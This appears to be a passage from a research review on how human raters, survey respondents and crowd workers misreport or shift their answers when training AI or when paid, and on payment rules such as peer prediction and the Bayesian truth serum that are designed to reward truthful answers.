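Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested what people do when they know that an AI will learn from them. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

Participants played 24 rounds as the second player and received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told them that half the offers came from a human partner and half from an AI. In the first experiment, 110 people were also told that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, while 103 others were told nothing about training. The people told about training rejected more offers of $3 or less (p = 0.01), but rejected offers of $4 or more about as often as the others did.

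Participants may have rejected low offers to earn more later. An AI that learns that people reject low offers might make better ones, and the bonus in the later session was three times as large. The second experiment therefore added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would encounter. This group also rejected more low offers than the control group, and about as many as people training an AI for themselves (p = 0.69 for the difference). Selfish planning can't easily explain this result, although Treiman and colleagues note that participants may have expected others to return the favour.

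Rejecting unfair offers cost participants little in this game. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it. Turning down $3 therefore cost 15 cents if that round was picked. If each offer came up equally often, rejecting all twelve low offers cost an average of 5 cents. People may behave differently when a day's wages depend on their answers.

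Participants training an AI also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer would be used for training, while the control group saw neither. The webcam may have made people feel watched and act as they wished to appear. This would be a framing effect, and the group training an AI for others doesn't rule it out because they saw the same picture. A control group with a webcam and a note that its choices were being recorded for another purpose would be a better comparison.

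Whether the extra rejections are misreports depends on what the AI was supposed to learn. If a developer wants to predict which offers people accept in ordinary life, the training data are misleading, because the same people would have accepted more offers. But a rejection may be a sincere answer if the developer wants to know how an AI should treat people. Coyne distinguishes raters who supply evidence from raters who have a say, but the instructions did not tell participants which role they had. The researchers never explained how the AI would learn, and they acknowledge that the results depend on what participants imagined.

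*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In all five, people changed their play to train the AI to make fair proposals. Those who had done this continued to play differently when they returned for another session, even after learning that their choices would no longer train an AI.

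Someone who had rejected offers only to steer the AI should have gone back to accepting them once the incentive was gone. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit, but participants might also have come to care more about fairness or wanted to be consistent. In each case, a developer who removes the incentive and asks the same raters again may not get the answers they would have given at first. Comparing them with new raters who had never heard about the training would be safer.

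The most recent experiments, in Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), reversed the AI's role. Some participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make in a later session. A selfish participant who expected to make the proposals should accept low offers, both to earn money immediately and to teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. Participants still rejected unfair offers.

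Treiman and colleagues see this as a sign that people relied on intuition more than on deliberate planning. It counts against the idea that they were maximising their own earnings. But a person can deliberately give up money to make an AI insist on fairness, so rejecting the offer doesn't show how much thought went into the decision. People also reject low offers in ultimatum games that involve no AI, so researchers need a control group to know how much of the behaviour is due to the training.

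### Steering a music recommender

Users of music and video services have a more personal reason to shape what an algorithm learns, since they will have to live with its recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, compare a naive user, who does whatever is most enjoyable now, with a strategic user, who also considers how each action will affect later recommendations. The strategic user tries to maximise the total enjoyment

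U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

where Z is the item recommended at each step, B is what the user does with it and T is the number of steps.

Suppose playing a catchy song to the end is worth 1 point of enjoyment and skipping it is worth nothing. The user expects playing it to bring ten similar songs worth 0.3 each, and skipping it to bring ten varied songs worth 0.5 each. Playing it gives 1 + 3 = 4 points and skipping it gives 5, so a strategic user skips a song they like. If this were the last song of the session, they would play it.

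To find out whether people behave this way, the researchers built a music player and recruited 750 participants, and analysed data from 657 of them. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half thought the study was about the tastes of the general population. The player chose songs at random regardless of what participants did, so the two groups did not hear systematically different music.

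Before the second session, the researchers told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. They told the rest neither. Participants told about likes and dislikes used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as those told about listening time. Almost all measures of behavior also differed between participants who expected recommendations and those who did not.

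These results show that people adapt to what they think an algorithm tracks, but not that they misreport. Someone who enjoys a song and presses "like" because the algorithm tracks likes has given a true answer they might not otherwise have given. Cen and colleagues describe this kind of behaviour as helping the algorithm learn the user's preferences. Their main measure counts likes and dislikes together, and can't show whether a participant pressed "like" on a song they didn't enjoy.

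The information may also have worked as a hint. A participant who hears that the algorithm will track the like button may assume that the researchers want people to use it. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't be the main explanation, partly because the promise of recommendations also changed behaviour. However, if people used the buttons to get better recommendations, the information should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations, and the researchers found no significant difference. They suggest that people who expected none may have planned ahead out of habit, as they do on real platforms, which would make the two groups more alike. Those people may also have wanted the study to learn their tastes correctly.

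The clearest descriptions of misreporting come from the survey at the end. Nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour to influence algorithms in daily life, and some said they ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many similar recommendations. But the survey asked whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it, and gave examples of both. These questions and examples may have helped participants remember what they had done, or encouraged them to describe ordinary clicks as a strategy. To count false likes directly, researchers could ask participants to rate the same songs again in private, after convincing them that no algorithm would use the second set of ratings.

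## Payment rules designed to reward truthful answers

A researcher can pay people for telling the truth, instead of changing what their answers decide, and see whether they answer differently. Paying for truth is easy when someone can check the answers. A platform that wants pictures labelled can mix in some it has already labelled and pay for each match. But if the question is which of two poems a rater prefers, only the rater knows the right answer.

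Peer prediction gets round this by paying people according to how their answers compare with other people's. It relies on one person's opinion being evidence about another's. For example, someone who likes a poem has some reason to think that others will like it too. The simplest version pays raters for agreeing. As Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, this encourages people to give the majority answer too often. Suppose raters call only 10% of replies offensive. A rater who finds one offensive may think there is a 40% chance that the next rater will agree. Answering "offensive" then has a 40% chance of earning the payment and "fine" has a 60% chance, so the rater does better by lying. But finding the reply offensive has raised the rater's estimate of the chance of a second "offensive" from 10% to 40%, and more elaborate rules reward this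 rise instead of agreement.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a rule called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents answer a question and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

score = ln(actual share of the answer / geometric mean of its predicted shares)

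An answer scores above zero if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. The full rule also rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 100 raters say whether a joke is offensive, and 40 say yes. Each of those 40 predicted that 50% would say yes, and each of the other 60 predicted 25%. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 0.5^0.4 × 0.25^0.6 = 0.33, so "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.33) = 0.19. The geometric mean for "no" is 0.64, so "no" scores ln(0.60/0.64) = −0.06. The minority answer earns more, whereas a rule that paid raters for agreeing with other raters would have favoured the majority.

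The 60 raters who said no had no reason to expect this. The table shows the scores each kind of rater expects if they treat their own prediction as exact and know what each side predicts.

| Rater's opinion | Share they expect to say yes | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 50% | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| Not offensive | 25% | −0.17 | 0.10 |

Each rater trusts their own prediction of how common their opinion is, and expects raters who disagree to lower the average prediction. They therefore expect their opinion to be more common than the group predicts, and expect to earn more by answering honestly.

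This works only if people who hold an opinion think it is more common than people who don't hold it do. In a 1977 experiment, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent" gave higher estimates of how many other students would do so than unwilling students did. The theory also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and updates them by the rules of probability. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real respondents do this.

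They therefore tested the rule on questions where they could detect false answers. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, 24 of which were made up. The top-scoring third of participants earned $25 in the truth-serum groups, while a randomly chosen third earned it in the control groups. Some people in each condition also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

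The 10-cent payment alone led people to claim more items, both real and invented. People paid by the truth serum claimed about as many real items as the control group but fewer invented ones, even when they also received 10 cents per claim. They also took longer, averaging 7 minutes 23 seconds compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds. Weaver and Prelec count careless answers as untruthful, so the drop in false claims could reflect less bragging, more careful reading or both.

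The truth-serum groups also read that the method rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had published it in *Science*. This message could have changed answers even without the money. But when the researchers paid people by the same scores without explaining them, people claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that the payments themselves had an effect. In another test, the truth serum removed a bias common in surveys about contributing to a public good.

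The payment rule can change the incentives of a whole group, but a developer can't use the scores to identify who misreported, because honest raters can also get low scores. In the joke example, 60 honest raters scored below zero.

### A bonus and a penalty for comparisons

Asking raters to predict percentages for every pair of replies would add a lot of work. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a rule that needs only one comparison from each rater.

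Suppose a rater compares replies A and B. The rule brings in a third reply, C, and two peers: Bea, who compared C with B, and Abe, who compared C with A. A rater who prefers A gets a bonus if Bea prefers C to B and a penalty if Abe prefers C to A. The payment is

payment = s_i × s_j − s_i × s_k

where s_i is 1 if the rater chose A and −1 if they chose B. For the peers, s_j (Bea) and s_k (Abe) are 1 if they chose C and −1 if they did not.

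| Bea's choice | Abe's choice | Payment for choosing A | Payment for choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | A over C | 2 | −2 |
| C over B | C over A | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | A over C | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | C over A | −2 | 2 |

The rater gains when the peers' answers put C between A and B in the order the rater reported, and loses when they put C between them in the opposite order. A platform can avoid fining people by adding 2 to every payment, which doesn't change the incentive.

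A rater who prefers A to B has some evidence that A is good and B is poor, so a third option, C, should be more likely to beat B than to beat A. This requires strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the majority for A over C must be larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley-Terry model has this property.

Suppose the three replies are equally likely to be in any order of quality. People choose the better reply 70% of the time when the two are next to each other in that order, and 80% of the time when one is the best and the other the worst. If the peers are honest, then on average a person earns 0.21 by answering honestly, loses 0.21 by lying, and earns nothing by tossing a coin.

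Chen and colleagues also describe a case in which the reasoning fails. People choose the better of two neighbouring replies 90% of the time, but the best over the worst only 60%. Most people still prefer the better reply in every pair, but an honest answer now loses 0.21 on average and a lie earns 0.21. This might happen if neighbouring replies differ by one obvious mistake, while the best and the worst differ in so many ways that raters struggle to compare them.

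When strong transitivity holds, the rule has a truthful equilibrium: a rater who expects everyone else to be honest earns the most by being honest too. This is weaker than strategyproofness, under which honesty is best whatever the others do. If the others answer by coin toss, every answer pays zero on average, so honesty has no advantage.

Raters could also settle on an equilibrium other than honesty. Chen and colleagues prove that no such equilibrium pays more than honesty if everyone follows the same strategy. If everyone answers at random or always picks the reply on the left, they earn nothing on average. If everyone reverses every answer, they earn exactly as much as they would by being honest, because payment depends only on whether answers match. Equilibria in which raters follow different strategies might pay more, but they would require complicated coordination.

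The researchers tested the rule on two existing datasets by calculating what people would have earned. One contained rankings of ten kinds of sushi by Japanese respondents. The main test used 249 women with similar backgrounds, so that differences in taste would not violate the model's assumptions. About 76% of them would have earned a positive amount on average, compared with about half when the researchers replaced everyone's answers with coin tosses. Among all 5,000 people in the dataset, 78.5% would have earned a positive amount on average. Strong transitivity held for only 69% of the sets of three kinds of sushi among the 249 women, so the rule seems to work despite some violations.

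The other dataset came from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. The rule rewarded users for agreeing with a friend about whether they listened to an artist and penalised them for agreeing with someone who was not a friend. For Lady Gaga, 76% of users would have earned a positive amount and the average payment was 0.37, while random answers would have earned close to nothing. The average payment for the Beatles was 0.14.

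These tests suggest that real preferences are similar enough for the rule to distinguish them from random answers. They can't show whether the rule makes people honest, because nobody in either dataset answered with the payment in mind. Almost a quarter of the women in the sushi test would have earned nothing or lost money for reporting their real tastes.

A bigger problem is that the rule can penalize people with unusual tastes for answering honestly. The model assumes that raters are alike before they see the items, which Chen and colleagues consider reasonable for judging the quality of AI replies but not for political opinions. Suppose 80% of raters rank three replies in the order A, C, B, the other 20% rank them B, C, A, and everyone knows which group they belong to. A rater in the smaller group who compares A with B loses 1.2 on average by answering honestly and gains 1.2 by lying.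 In a public consultation, the rule could therefore suppress the minority opinions that the developer wants to hear.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models instead of human raters. They reward a model's answer for helping a second model predict a third model's answer. They consider the assumption that all participants start with the same beliefs the biggest practical barrier, but prove that a large and varied pool of models can mostly make up for differences in those beliefs.

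### Threshold bonuses and full rankings

Under the bonus-penalty rule, raters get the highest average score by answering honestly, but they may not care about their average score. A platform might pay a bonus only to raters who score above a cut-off, or stop giving work to those below it. Zhang and colleagues show that raters may then do better by lying.

One example is the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for agreement on rare answers. If raters call 10% of replies harmful, agreeing on "harmful" pays 1/0.1 = 10 and agreeing on "harmless" pays 1/0.9 = 1.11. Two honest raters might both say "harmful" for 6% of replies and both say "harmless" for 86%.

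| Strategy | Average payment | Chance of scoring 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 1.56 | 6% |
| Always say "harmful" | 1.00 | 10% |

A rater who is paid the score itself has an incentive to answer honestly, but one who gets a bonus only for a score of 10 has an incentive to always say "harmful".

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, stochastic dominance. Under this standard, answering honestly must give a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers higher scores, wherever the cut-off is set. One way to meet this standard is to turn each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, but that makes pay depend heavily on luck.

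Their own rule, enforced agreement, works for questions with two possible answers. The platform decides in advance how many of each answer it will count, for example 50 "yes" and 50 "no" out of 100. If a rater says "yes" 70 times, the platform changes 20 randomly chosen "yes" answers to "no" before checking how often the rater agrees with a peer. Raters therefore can't gain by overusing the popular answer. In simulations with 50 raters and 500 tasks, this rule usually cost less than the alternatives for the same level of rater effort.

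Weaver and Prelec's experiment had a cut-off of this kind, because only the top third of participants earned the $25. Prelec's theorem concerns average scores, so it did not guarantee that honesty was the best way to win. People claimed fewer invented items anyway, perhaps because they trusted the statement that honesty paid.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, proposed a simpler rule that meets the stricter standard when raters rank several replies. A rater's score is the number of pairs of replies they order the same way as a peer, minus the number they order differently, added up over all peers. If a rater ranks three replies A, B, C and a peer ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so this peer adds 1 to the rater's score.

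This rule pays raters for simply agreeing with a peer, which failed in the example of the offensive reply because a peer was more likely to answer "fine" even when the rater disagreed. With two replies that nobody has read yet, "A is better" is as likely an answer as "B is better". A rater who finds A better should therefore expect a peer to be more likely to agree than to disagree. Under this assumption, an honest ranking gives the best chance of reaching any given score, even if some raters are more accurate than others. The rule also works for top-three lists and for sorting replies into tiers.

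Raters could still agree beforehand to submit the same ranking. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggest that platforms shuffle and rephrase the replies for each rater. They also tested the rule on the sushi data, where real rankings usually earned more than random ones, though not at every score level. A person's average pay fell as the researchers scrambled that person's ranking.

### A cue that every rater sees

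The ordinal-agreement rule works less well when raters can coordinate on signals that take little effort to observe. Academic reviewers, for example, might rank papers by the authors' institutions instead of reading them. An anchor on the screen can have the same effect even if no rater intends to cheat.

Suppose tastes differ so much that raters split evenly between any two of three replies. Two raters then agree half the time, and the bonus-penalty rule pays nothing on average. Now suppose the platform shows a random number beside each reply and presents it as an automatic grader's quality score. The scores sway the raters, who choose the higher-scored reply 70% of the time when the two scores are adjacent in rank and 80% of the time when they are the highest and lowest.

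Agreement rises from 50% to 58% for neighbouring scores (0.7² + 0.3²) and to 68% for the highest and lowest (0.8² + 0.2²). The payments rise too:

| How the rater answers | How the others answer | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| By taste, ignoring the scores | Swayed by the scores | 0 |
| Swayed by the scores | Swayed by the scores | 0.21 |
| Always picks the higher score | Swayed by the scores | 0.40 |
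| Always picks the higher score | Always pick the higher score | 0.67 |

Honest raters earned the same 0.21 when the replies really differed in quality, because the rule can't distinguish a shared anchor from shared judgment. Raters who resist the anchor earn less than those who follow it. Raters who notice the pattern have a reason to stop judging the replies, and if all of them do, the data will contain only the random scores.

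The Bayesian truth serum can also reward answers shifted by an anchor. If a number on the screen raises the share of raters who call the joke offensive from 40% to 60%, but raters predict only 45% on average, "offensive" scores ln(0.60/0.45) = 0.29. The bonus disappears if raters foresee how much the number will affect everyone's answers.

The bonus-penalty rule does not reward every framing effect. Raters who share a habit of picking the reply on the left earn nothing from it on average, because a reply's position does not indicate whether it is better. The rule does reward raters who rely on the same cues attached to the reply itself, such as its length, a label or a famous author's name.

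The platform could detect the anchor by shuffling the displayed scores separately for each rater. In this example, agreement would fall back to 50% and the average payment to zero. If agreement stayed high, the raters must be responding to something in the replies.

### A field test of choice-matching

Choice-matching, which Prelec and three colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a second question with real money at stake. The researcher groups people who give similar answers to the main question, and each person's payoff depends partly on how others in their group answered the second. Someone who misreports is grouped with people who have different preferences and may be paid according to those people's choices.

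Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, tried this in an online survey of Warsaw residents aged up to forty. In the main question, which was hypothetical, respondents stated the most they would pay in extra tax each year for five years to put solar panels in the city's public spaces.

Before this question, all respondents decided how to split 1,000 zloty (about €220) between themselves and a foundation that plants forests. The researchers promised to carry out the decisions of three people chosen at random. In the choice-matching group, they also promised to pick three more people at random, who would donate the average amount chosen by respondents who gave similar answers about the solar panels. Someone who wanted to keep most of the money but claimed to value the panels highly might therefore have to donate as much as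 people who really valued them.

The researchers left out the three fastest respondents in each group and analysed the answers of the remaining 195.

| Amount for solar panels | Ordinary survey | Choice-matching |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 198 zloty | 300 zloty |
| Median | 100 zloty | 120 zloty |
| Middle half of answers | 20–200 zloty | 60–400 zloty |

The difference between the two distributions was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The estimated average increase was 84 zloty, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 168, in a model that allowed for answers of zero.

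Zawojska and Krawczyk argue that the increase is plausible because Carson and Groves's theory suggests that people often have reason to understate what they would pay when a survey asks for an amount. But nobody knows what the panels were worth to these respondents, so the higher answers are not necessarily more truthful.

The incentive to be honest was also weak. Choice-matching needs people with similar views on solar panels to make similar forest donations, but the correlation between the two answers was only 0.19 in the choice-matching group (p = 0.06). In a follow-up survey of 166 other people from the same respondent pool, about half expected generous forest donors to offer more for solar panels, while more than a quarter expected them to offer less. Only about 3% of participants would have their donation set by their group, so a false answer that moved someone into a group whose average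 donation was 100 zloty further from what they wanted had an expected cost of about 3 zloty. The explanation of the rule therefore probably affected answers more than the money did.

That explanation may have made people more honest or more careful, but it could also have acted as a frame. Although the researchers kept specific amounts out of their examples to avoid anchoring, the text reminded people of the 1,000 zloty, of which they had just given away almost 700 on average, before they stated an amount that was usually much smaller. This could have pulled answers upwards, and people who had been generous to the forest may have wanted to be consistent. The two groups considered the solar panels equally important, which the researchers take as evidence that the longer text alone did not cause the increase, but an anchor could raise the amount without making the project seem more important.

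A better control group would read almost the same text, but with the extra donations set by the average of randomly chosen respondents. Their answers about solar panels would then not affect anyone's money, but they would still be reminded of the 1,000 zloty.

### Payment as a test for strategy

If answers change when a platform starts paying for truthful answers, the old incentives may have been distorting them, or raters may now be trying harder. More effort should make answers more consistent on all items, including those where raters have nothing to gain by misreporting. If answers change only where raters had something to gain, and the old answers were all skewed in the direction that would have helped them, strategy is the better explanation. The comparison group should receive the same average pay and a similar message about honesty, so that neither can explain the difference.

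If the answers do not change under the payment rule, framing remains a possible cause, because anchored raters already believe they are answering honestly. But the raters may also have been honest and unaffected by framing from the start. They may have misunderstood the rule, as people often do even with simpler rules, or the payment may have been too small.

Chen and colleagues assume that raters care only about their pay and have no wish to distort the ranking, so their rule addresses the pay motive but not the outcome motive. In the example where people recognise the better of two neighbouring replies 70% of the time, a lie earns about 0.43 units less than an honest answer. At 10 cents a unit, a rater who lies in 200 comparisons gives up about $8.50. A contractor with no interest in the model would probably rather have the money, but someone who cares about how a widely used chatbot discusses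 abortion might give it up to influence the model. The developer can raise the payment, but doesn't know how much the outcome is worth to each rater, and larger payments also mean larger random gains and losses for honest raters. When the answers fall on a single scale, using the median removes the reason to exaggerate without any payment.

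## Experiments and records from crowdsourced labelling

Crowdsourced workers usually label a tiny share of the data and can't tell how the developer will use their labels, so they have little reason to steer the result. Pay gives them a stronger motive to misreport, because platforms often pay a fixed sum per task, and a dissatisfied client can refuse to pay or stop offering work.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, paid crowd workers £1.95 to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The average times they report add up to about nine minutes, not counting the instructions, so the pay was roughly £12.80 an hour. A worker who spent 15 seconds on each figure and accepted them all would have earned almost £47 an hour.

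### Screening and what the client wants

Clients try to keep such workers out by checking their records. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) admitted only workers with at least 50 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%, a standard requirement on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Workers had to explain each label briefly, and the researchers disabled copying to make it harder to pass the task to a chatbot. They still rejected 1,163 of the 2,363 submissions, mainly because the explanations were meaningless or obviously pasted. Approved submissions took 3 minutes on average and all submissions 2 minutes 20 seconds, so the rejected ones must have averaged about 1 minute 40 seconds. A high approval rate is evidently a poor guide to how carefully someone will do the next task.

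Clients also compare workers' answers. *Minority Reports* (2025), a paper on the cost and quality of labelling, mentions a method that identifies adversarial workers by their repeated disagreements and filters them out. A worker who knows about such filters has a reason to give the answer others are likely to give.

Some clients check workers' answers against their own. When OpenAI hired contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it tested candidates on tasks such as flagging sensitive text and ranking replies. It favoured candidates whose answers agreed with those of its researchers, according to Ouyang, Wu and colleagues in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

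Suppose a candidate privately agrees with the researchers on 70% of the test items but can guess their answer on 90%, and the pass mark is 75%. The candidate would fail by answering honestly but can pass by guessing what the researchers chose. If the client later spot-checks the work against its own answers, the rater has a reason to keep guessing. The data would then score very well on the client's own measure, even though the rater reported someone else's preference on at least a fifth of the items.

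This is a problem only if the client wants the rater's own opinion. As Coyne notes, checking answers against the designers' labels suits raters who are meant to stand in for the designers. Screening can also raise agreement when nobody misreports, by selecting people who think like the researchers. To tell misreporting from selection, a developer could compare raters' answers on the test with their answers to similar items that the raters know nobody will check. Honest raters should agree with the researchers about equally often on both.

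### False answers that bring in money

Some workers lie to get the job. In four studies on MTurk, Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, found that a substantial number of participants misstated details such as their demographics or the products they owned to qualify. They did so both when the study stated its criteria and when they could infer them from an earlier rejection or from similar studies.

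The paper's subtitle is "When Most Prescreening Responses Are Honest but Most Study Participants Are Impostors". Both can be true when few workers qualify. If 20 of 1,000 workers own a rare product and 5% of the other 980 falsely claim to, the study admits 20 owners and 49 impostors. About 95% of the workers answer truthfully, but 71% of those admitted are impostors. A developer who looks for nurses or speakers of a rare language on a general platform has the same problem.

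Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues measured lies about study eligibility in a randomised experiment with 2,275 members of a US survey panel (*Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, 2019). They offered payment for a one-minute survey on vaccines. In some groups, people qualified only if they had had a flu vaccine in the past six months, and in others only if they had not. In a control group, where the answer did not affect payment, 52.2% reported a recent vaccine.

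| Who qualified for payment | Reported a recent vaccine, $5 offer | $10 offer | $20 offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a recent vaccine | 63.1% | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| People without one | 46.5% | 41.8% | 46.7% |

If the control group was honest, 47.8% of each group had not had the vaccine. The extra 10.9 percentage points in the first $5 group therefore represent 22.8% (10.9/47.8) of the people who should have said no. Across the six groups, estimates of this share ranged from 10.5% to 22.8%.

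Reversing the criterion makes this strong evidence that people gave false answers to get paid. A general tendency to say yes would have raised the figures in both rows, but the answers moved towards whichever one paid. Some of the false answers may not have been deliberate lies, since a person who can't remember whether a vaccination was five or seven months ago may choose the answer that benefits them. People did not give more false answers when offered $20 instead of $5, so a developer can't count on lower pay to make people more honest.

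People who lie about their eligibility for a study may or may not answer its later questions honestly. Everyone who qualified also rated three statements about childhood vaccines, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 (hesitant) to 5 (favourable). In the control group, vaccinated people averaged 3.87 and unvaccinated people 3.58. In the group where people were paid more for saying they were vaccinated, about one in six of those who said so must have been lying. If the liars gave their real opinions, the average should have fallen to about 3.82, and it was 3.81. In the group where people were paid more for saying they were unvaccinated, the expected average was 3.62 on the same assumption, but the actual average was 3.43. Some vaccinated people may have pretended to be sceptical of vaccines, though the difference could also be due to chance.

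*Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, a review of research on the platform, describes similar evidence from an experiment in which crowd workers reported the results of virtual dice rolls that affected their pay. The reports departed from what fair dice would produce, even when workers had little to gain. Researchers using this design can't tell whether a particular worker lied, but they know how honest reports should be distributed across the group, which they don't know for preference data.

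Payment also attracts survey bots and organised fraud, according to *Digital Deception*. A bot has no preferences that it could misreport, so the developer needs to remove its answers regardless of the incentives or wording used.

### Answers that shorten the work

Respondents can also misreport to avoid extra questions. A survey might ask whether someone owns a car and, if so, its make, age and mileage, then do the same for bicycles and boats. In this interleaved format, people can learn that every yes leads to more follow-up questions. The grouped format asks all the yes-or-no questions before any follow-ups, so respondents don't learn this until they have answered them all.

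Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format*, compared the two formats using mostly non-sensitive topics. Earlier experiments had asked about mental health, where people might say no out of embarrassment. The format generally still mattered, and its effect grew with the number of yes-or-no questions and the difficulty of the follow-ups. This pattern fits people who learn to avoid work. But where the researchers could check the answers, the grouped format was no more accurate, and more of its follow-up answers were missing. Some respondents may have skipped follow-ups instead of answering no to the earlier questions.

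People may also say yes too often when a list of questions requires nothing further, so more yeses in the grouped format do not necessarily mean more truthful answers. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) tested this by linking answers in a telephone survey to administrative records. Many noes in the interleaved format should conflict with the records if that format encourages false denials, and many yeses in the grouped format should conflict with them if it encourages automatic agreement. The results strongly supported false denials and gave less support to automatic agreement, although the effect did not appear everywhere.

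Beck and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in data labelling. They recruited 2,784 US crowd workers through Prolific and showed each worker ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a suggested value for one entry. Workers had to say whether the value was correct. A randomly chosen half also had to type in the right value whenever they said the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had chosen the suggestions, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

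Workers who had to type corrections rejected fewer suggestions, as the theory of work avoidance predicts. They accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). With four wrong and three correct suggestions, this difference in accuracy means that if the share of errors they missed rose by one percentage point, the share of correct values they rejected fell by about six points. In a statistical model that controlled for workers' characteristics, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but the fall in false rejections remained.

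Beck and colleagues emphasise the errors that workers let through, but the fall in false rejections may have another cause. A worker who has to supply the right number must look for it, and may find that the suggested one was right. To test for avoidance more directly, a researcher could make every worker type the value, whether they accept or reject the suggestion. If rejections rise when both answers take the same effort, workers had been avoiding the typing.

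### The layout of the screen and the order of the items

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested how the labelling screen affects answers. They randomly assigned 917 US workers on Prolific to one of five designs for labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each worker labelled up to 50 tweets. Every design used the same 3,000 tweets and definitions, and three workers labelled each tweet in each design.

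| Design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

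The single screen produced the fewest labels of either kind. Seeing the two labels side by side may have made them look like alternatives, which would be a framing effect. But workers may also have been saving effort, since they could finish a tweet on that screen with one click and needed two to apply both labels. A version with a separate yes-or-no answer for each label on the same screen would keep the labels side by side but take the same number of clicks whatever the answers.

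In the two designs with a separate round for each label, workers also applied each label less often when it came second. The share labelled offensive was 59.0% when that label came first and 54.4% when it came second. Avoiding follow-up questions can't explain the drop, because a yes led to no extra work. Kern and colleagues suggest that workers were tired by the second round. The tweets may also have seemed milder on a second reading.

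Some of the other differences are small. When each tweet had two screens, asking about hate speech first raised the share of tweets labelled as hate speech by 1.4 percentage points. Kern and colleagues report that this is statistically significant after accounting for the clustering of tweets within workers. But each group had only about 180 workers, so five of them applying the label to 80% of their tweets instead of 30% would shift the group's share by about as much. An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, from 2022, found a larger effect, with workers labelling 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

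The screen also affected the models that Kern and colleagues trained on the labels. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on tweets with and without the label. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels scored 0.772, while the others scored between 0.792 and 0.802. The single-screen model also did worst on test labels from workers who had used the same screen, so a mismatch between training and test labels doesn't fully explain the gap.

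The study did not repeat any screen design with a new group of workers, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement about individual tweets came from the design and how much from asking different people.

Language models are an unusual comparison for human workers because they earn no wage and have no reason to finish early. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, which varied, among other things, whether the model also had to state its confidence. As the title indicates, the labels depended on the design, which suggests that design effects can arise without a pay motive. But models learn from text people wrote, and may react to a question's format for different reasons than human workers do, so this result doesn't show why human workers react to it.

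The items a worker has just labelled also affect how they label the next one. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn examined whether workers' successive labels were correlated in three crowdsourced datasets. They found that after giving one label, a worker may be more likely to repeat it or more likely to switch, and that a poor item can raise or lower the score of the next one. Beck and colleagues also cite their own 2024 study among the evidence that presentation order affects labelling.

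Contrast can explain why an item scores higher after a poor one. But workers may also switch labels because they think a long run of the same answer will look suspicious to the client, which would be misreporting for pay. To separate the two, the client can tell a random half of the workers that it expects no particular mix of answers and won't check for runs. This should reduce the defensive switching but leave the contrast effect in place.

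### Suggested labels from an AI

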